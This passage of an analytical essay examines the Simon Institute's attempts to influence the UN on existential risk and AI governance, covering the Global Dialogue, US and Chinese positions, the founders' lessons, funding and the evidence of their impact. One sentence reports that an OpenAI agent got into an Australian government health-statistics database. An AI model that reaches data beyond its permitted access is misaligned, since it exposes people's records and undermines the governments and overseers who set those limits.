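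More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the Dialogue's July meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is a difficulty for anyone who comes to the UN mainly to prevent catastrophe, because governments have the votes. It also suggests that Stauffer is right to offer access and safety together, since many states have little reason to work on safety alone.

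Stauffer had described the Dialogue as a forum for negotiating universal norms, but so far it has been a place for discussion. Gill told delegates that it is "not a top-down platform" and that he wanted to connect national approaches rather than create a single model. Costa Rica made the most concrete proposal in his session, suggesting that states agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the next meeting. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that such technical steps are possible even while geopolitical tension rises. Costa Rica's suggestions closely resemble what the Simon Institute had proposed in 2023, though this does not show that the institute influenced them. They would help countries compare evidence, but they fall far short of a system for verifying what developers do.

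Time is also short. The Panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

### Washington, Beijing and deals outside the UN

At the Dialogue, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and said that nobody should force countries to choose sides, according to Xinhua's *中方代表在联合国人工智能治理全球对话首次会议上发言* (2026). Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative. China gives up little by supporting a UN forum that cannot bind anyone, and it is building an alternative at the same time.

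The United States sent a White House adviser to Geneva, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. It has put more effort into Pax Silica, its own partnership on supply chains for chips and AI, which had 24 signatories by the summer. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that the administration was also talking to allies about joint responses to certain security threats. But Kratsios warned at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety of frontier AI, on 23 September 2026, that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year of UN meetings and a scientific report had not changed the American position. The Council cannot impose a position either, because the United States and China both have vetoes.

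The heads of two leading AI companies sounded more willing. At the same meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards to measure capabilities and assess risks, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed systems that would let states evaluate frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). These proposals give some support to the institute's old assumption that companies would accept outside checks. But that month President Trump had a group of top executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

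The best evidence for Nuño's view is a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation lists separately from the UN's processes. In July, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a training and research foundation, had already argued that the major powers were beginning to agree on the most catastrophic dangers. If so, the two governments can deal with each other directly when they see a common threat. But an agreement about incidents falls far short of the restraint Nuño had in mind, and nothing in the Center's account suggests that it slows the race.

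Other initiatives outside the UN also have gaps, and a smaller forum evidently doesn't guarantee stronger commitments or the right members. In an expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, speakers dismissed the World AI Cooperation Organization as mostly optics, with no clear commitments, no Western members and few African ones. Several participants also questioned what Pax Silica offers, since it has no public framework or roadmap.

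National policy has not filled the gap. Tanner and colleagues describe an American executive order of June 2026 under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. The EU has binding rules but postponed the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. This supports the founders' claim that national policy is probably not sufficient, at least as it stands. The sceptics' strongest point also still holds, because a change of policy in Washington would do more for safety than anything the Dialogue has produced so far.

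Countries other than the United States and China have a direct stake. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. A deal between the United States and China would give Australia no say in how the two handle such cases, and no right to hear about them. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw a role for the UN. One compared it to an orchestra conductor, because it would coordinate agreements that others make. The participants also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems.

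Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for more than coordination. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this would involve common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and accountability for the companies (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). These proposals are close to the verification regime that Stauffer wants.

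The General Assembly could adopt such a framework by majority vote, without US support. But it would then be a recommendation, which the United States could ignore, and the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade the US government.

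## What the founders say they learned from working with the UN

Seifert and Stauffer learned about working with the UN from dinners, workshops and grant applications, and have little first-hand experience of persuading great powers. Most of their lessons are in the Simon Institute's review of its first year, published in April 2022. By their own count, they had held 18 events for 504 attendees, published 14 texts and built a database of 270 key contacts with about 144,000 Swiss francs.

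Seifert and Stauffer began with the theory that policymakers already have more information than they can use and need help turning it into decisions. Stauffer (2020) argued this in *How to guard the guardians themselves*, a talk at the online effective altruism conference EAGxVirtual. The two had interviewed 30 officials and diplomats and reviewed 111 publications on four ways to help. Two looked promising: multi-criteria decision analysis, a formal procedure for scoring options against several criteria, and "serious games", in which people act out a crisis and see the results of their choices. Nudges (small changes in how choices are presented) and more diverse teams did worse, partly because hardly anyone had studied them in politics. The evidence was middling for all four, and Stauffer said he could not tell whether any of them led to decisions that helped more people.

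In the interviews, everyone Stauffer asked knew that decision-making at their institution needed to improve, but they had no time to change it. UN staff wanted evidence before they would consider a training course. Some diplomats told him that nobody can control policymaking and that one should "network, network, network", which he found a bit cynical.

### A simulation and a dinner

The founders put their theory into practice with a serious game, a three-hour exercise about an outbreak of an engineered pathogen. In 2020 Stauffer planned to launch a game of this kind at the World Economic Forum and then take it to the UN. A year and a half later the exercise had stalled. It took too much time out of a diplomat's day, a problem Stauffer's interviewees had already told him about. Many diplomats would also have needed security clearance to take part. Nuño, the EA Forum commenter who doubted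 that the UN mattered, asked why and got no answer. COVID-19 then moved UN events online, into slots too short for an intensive exercise.

A dinner went much better. In November 2021, biosecurity researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute came to Geneva for a meeting of the states in the Biological Weapons Convention. The founders arranged meals for them, including a dinner with senior people from national delegations and international organisations. The dinner cost $6,000 to $7,000, including staff time. A grantmaker who funds biosecurity work said it would have been worth paying about $50,000 for, though one person's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of its value. Still, the researchers heard personal opinions and inside information that diplomats rarely share in a formal session, which suggests that the diplomats who had recommended networking were right.

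The founders concluded that they should go where diplomats already meet, starting with national missions and training programmes in Geneva. Their later AI briefings for missions fit this lesson. Newcomers still find it hard to gain access. Stauffer and colleagues call this a "chicken and egg problem" in their slides, because outsiders need to have engaged with policymakers before they can engage with them.

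Working with established institutions was one way to get around this. Clarissa Rios Rojas of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asked the founders to help design a two-day online workshop on catastrophic risks. About 30 people came, half researchers and half people who manage risk in international organisations. Afterwards, the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council said they wanted to understand such risks better. Nuño's first reaction was "nice!", but he then pointed out that saying so committed them to almost nothing.

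The founders chose this quiet approach deliberately. In the comments on Stauffer and Seifert's launch post, a reader called MichaelA asked whether public campaigns might create opportunities, as climate marches seem to have done. Seifert answered that public advocacy creates "windows of implementation". He said politicians under pressure do whatever looks best at the time, so pressure helps only once someone has a worked-out proposal ready. He also cited research, mostly American, in which an advocate's connections and knowledge of institutions predicted a campaign's success, but its budget did not. This fits the founders' experience, but it doesn't show that connections cause success, since people who win campaigns also gain connections.

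### Explaining unlikely dangers to busy officials

Officials asked the founders why they should focus on unlikely events when so many dangerous things are already happening. The founders took this as a sign that many policymakers understand probability even less than expected. They wanted officials to see that a rare event can matter more than a common one if it is bad enough.

This is probably only part of the explanation. An official may understand the argument and still have a mandate, a budget and a minister all focused on this year's emergencies. Explaining probability better would not change any of those.

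Talk of existential risk also put people off for opposite reasons. Optimistic policymakers disliked the subject and wanted to discuss progress. Others thought the proposed solutions were too techno-utopian and clashed with their idea of living sustainably within the planet's limits. The founders adapted their wording to each UN forum, but some researchers still found it not technical enough, and some policymakers found it too theoretical. They planned at least two studies to test their messages on different audiences.

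The founders say shared experience helped them more than wording did. They called COVID-19 and the nuclear risks around the war in Ukraine "a blessing in disguise" in the sense that these gave every audience an example from which to imagine something worse. An official document that already used their concepts could help in the same way, and the UN published one in September 2021.

### Our Common Agenda and the Summit of the Future

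For the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020, member states asked Secretary-General António Guterres for recommendations on the organisation's future. His answer, *Our Common Agenda*, used the terms "future generations" and "existential risk". Several of its proposals appear in the summary by finm and ab (2021), *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, on the EA Forum:

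- a Futures Lab to assess how policies would affect the future, and a special envoy for future generations
- a report on global risks every five years
- an Emergency Platform to bring governments and others together in a complex global crisis
- a new role for the Trusteeship Council, which once supervised territories on their way to independence and has been inactive since 1994, as a forum that acts on behalf of future generations.

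The founders counted 17 of the report's 69 proposals as directly relevant to longtermist goals, though they don't identify the 17 in their review. They had expected to work hard to reach the organisations responsible for the agenda, but those organisations contacted them first. The Secretary-General's office also asked them to contribute.

Seifert and Stauffer attribute the report's language to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and to staff at the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, who knew people in Guterres's office. This supports the founders' view that insiders get results. It also means that the biggest opening of their first year came through other people's existing contacts.

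Guterres had proposed a Summit of the Future for 2023, and the founders planned their next two years around it. They intended to brief a high-level advisory board on existential risk, help with the first global risk report, find states willing to form an alliance, and bring Ord to Geneva. The summit was then postponed by a year. By the spring of 2023, IISD listed it for 2024 and a separate summit on the Sustainable Development Goals for September 2023.

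When governments met in September 2024, they adopted three main documents, none of them legally binding: the Pact for the Future, the Global Digital Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations. The declaration asks governments to look beyond short-term goals when they make policy, according to an *International Peace Institute* notice for a discussion about how to put it into practice (Kimon, 2025).

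UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted an earlier declaration on the same subject in 1997, and finm and ab found no sign that it had changed anything. They also warned in 2021 of a "very large gap between words and practice" in international diplomacy. But they noted that UN bodies tend to last a long time, which is a reason to care more about new institutions than new declarations.

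By that standard the Global Digital Compact has gone furthest, because the UN's two AI bodies grew out of it. The founders' 2022 plans for the summit did not mention the Compact, even though Guterres's report had proposed it and suggested that it cover AI regulation. Yet by 2024 the institute had staff who could comment on each draft. The founders had prepared for the right summit without knowing which part would matter most to them, and their contacts and staff proved more useful than their original plan.

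### Caution and money

The founders say they learned in their first year that it is possible to work on international policy with little risk of doing harm. Their main precaution was to leave policy ideas to subject experts and make no recommendations of their own. They worried about confusing important concepts, putting off allies, steering people towards work of little value, and taking up so much of the field that they discouraged other groups. People with experience of international policy told them the work was not very risky, while those who knew the UN less well were more concerned.

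The founders reasonably side with the experienced group. But in their first year they kept the risks low by working in small groups and making no recommendations. That year is therefore weak evidence about the risks of their work from 2023 on, when they began to propose policies for AI.

Potential funders had worried about this kind of harm. The founders sent six proposals worth about $600,000 to EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors in the movement, and received $46,000, or less than 8%. The funders' main concern was that the founders had little record of engaging carefully with policymakers, while their plans were ambitious and public. Applying as an organisation also hurt their chances, because funders found an institute harder to assess than two individuals and feared that it would be harder to close if it failed. The fund that gave the money wanted to see a minimal version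 first and made the founders agree not to seek other grants above 100,000 francs until March 2022.

This frustrated the founders, who argued that a lack of money was itself a source of risk because they would have nobody to spare in a crisis. Smaller sums came from elsewhere. The Swiss government agreed to grant 50,000 francs for work on existential risk and international law, the Geneva Science-Policy Interface agreed to 30,000 for the pandemic exercise, and private donors gave about 68,000.

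Larger grants followed within months. By July 2022 the institute had received $820,000 from the Future Fund and more than $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's entry on the institute. The Future Fund was the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November.

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, later recommended $1,461,194 over two years and filed the grant under risks from advanced AI. Its undated grant page describes the institute as working on global catastrophic risks in general. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists the same grant but describes the institute's work as "governing frontier AI". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists another $400,000 among the grants recommended to the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn.

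These four sums total about $3.1 million, compared with the $4.3 million the founders had sought in 2022 for a team to work on *Our Common Agenda* until 2025. Nearly all of the $3.1 million came from funders already concerned about existential risk. The grants show that those funders came to trust the founders, but they are not evidence that diplomats found the work useful.

### Whether the work changed anything

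At the launch, Stauffer and Seifert gave themselves until March 2023 to show first signs of impact, and gave their governing board the power to close the institute if it failed. One board member, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, described the board's task as finding out whether the founders "are visionary, entirely naïve, or full of cognitive biases". They named five signs to look for within 18 months. After 12 months, their own review had this to report:

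| Expected sign | Evidence after one year |
|---|---|
| Policymakers use the institute's insights and tools | Discussions with the Swiss government about applying one paper, but no example of a decision |
| Policymakers understand catastrophic risks better | Good feedback, and two organisations that wanted to learn more |
| Longtermists understand international policymaking better | Good feedback from researchers in Oxford and Cambridge |
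| People improve their career plans | About 33 advice calls and a few examples |
| Research passes peer review | One of three submitted papers accepted, two rejected |

The founders got senior people to a dinner, filled a workshop and earned invitations from UN bodies, but in their review they do not identify any government or UN decision that would have gone differently without them. They call their estimates of their own impact educated guesses "at best" and ask readers not to put much confidence in them. The review covers only one year, most of it under pandemic restrictions, which is a short time to change a decision at the UN. Seifert had said at the launch that he expected most of the impact to come 5 to 20 years later. More substantial outputs have followed, including what Digital Watch calls the first UN report on existential risk, but publishing a report does not mean that a decision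 changed.

Stauffer and colleagues anticipated this problem in their workshop slides, where they raise the objection that engaging with international policymaking is "not tractable". So many people and events affect a UN decision that nobody can trace what one participant contributed, and the results come too slowly to learn from. Money may go to waste without anyone noticing. The UN also suffers from inertia, as the Security Council's failure to reform shows, and it may be too slow for urgent problems. Stauffer and colleagues accept that all of this is worse at the UN than in national politics.

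Seifert and Stauffer say that a lack of evidence is no reason to stay away from the UN, that there are success stories, and that if international cooperation is necessary, someone has to work out how to achieve it. They also say that the UN is not a single actor run from the top, so one part may make progress while another is stuck. Finally, they see working with the UN as a way to find out where doing so isn't worth the effort.

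The reply about necessity works only for someone who already believes the UN is needed, which sceptics dispute. Difficulty also gives a funder with other options a reason to spend less, though not to give up altogether. The idea of learning by trying is more persuasive, and the stalled exercise is a good example, since a year was enough to show that diplomats would not come. But this kind of learning depends on feedback, and while the founders could quickly see who turned up, they had no comparable way to find out whether a dinner had affected a negotiation, which was the original objection.

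Because the founders mostly worked with partners, Nuño was also "really unsure" about the institute's counterfactual value (what would have been lost without it) and its Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among partners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a workshop is worth 100 with both partners, 80 if the Cambridge centre runs it alone, and nothing if the institute does. The institute's counterfactual value is then 20. Its Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it joins first (0) and when it joins second (20), which is 10. If the institute claimed the full 100, it would overstate its share tenfold. According to the founders, Rios Rojas told them that their help had been instrumental in designing the Cambridge workshop, but they did not estimate in their review what the centre could have done without them.

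Nuño also wanted an estimate of how much another $4 million would improve *Our Common Agenda*, and how much money the agenda would influence. Nuño still thought a grant made sense as a long shot that would be valuable if it worked, and found the work on the agenda and with the Swiss government potentially very exciting.

In his short reply, Seifert called the critiques "very reasonable", said that the institute now had about two years of funding, and accepted that Nuño might "remain on the fence". Nuño later reread the exchange and regretted showing too little respect for how hard it is to run an organisation. Nuño called the standard behind the critiques "in some sense inhuman" and said that similar feedback would now go to the founders in private. But Nuño did not withdraw the criticism, saying "I don't think I'm exactly wrong."
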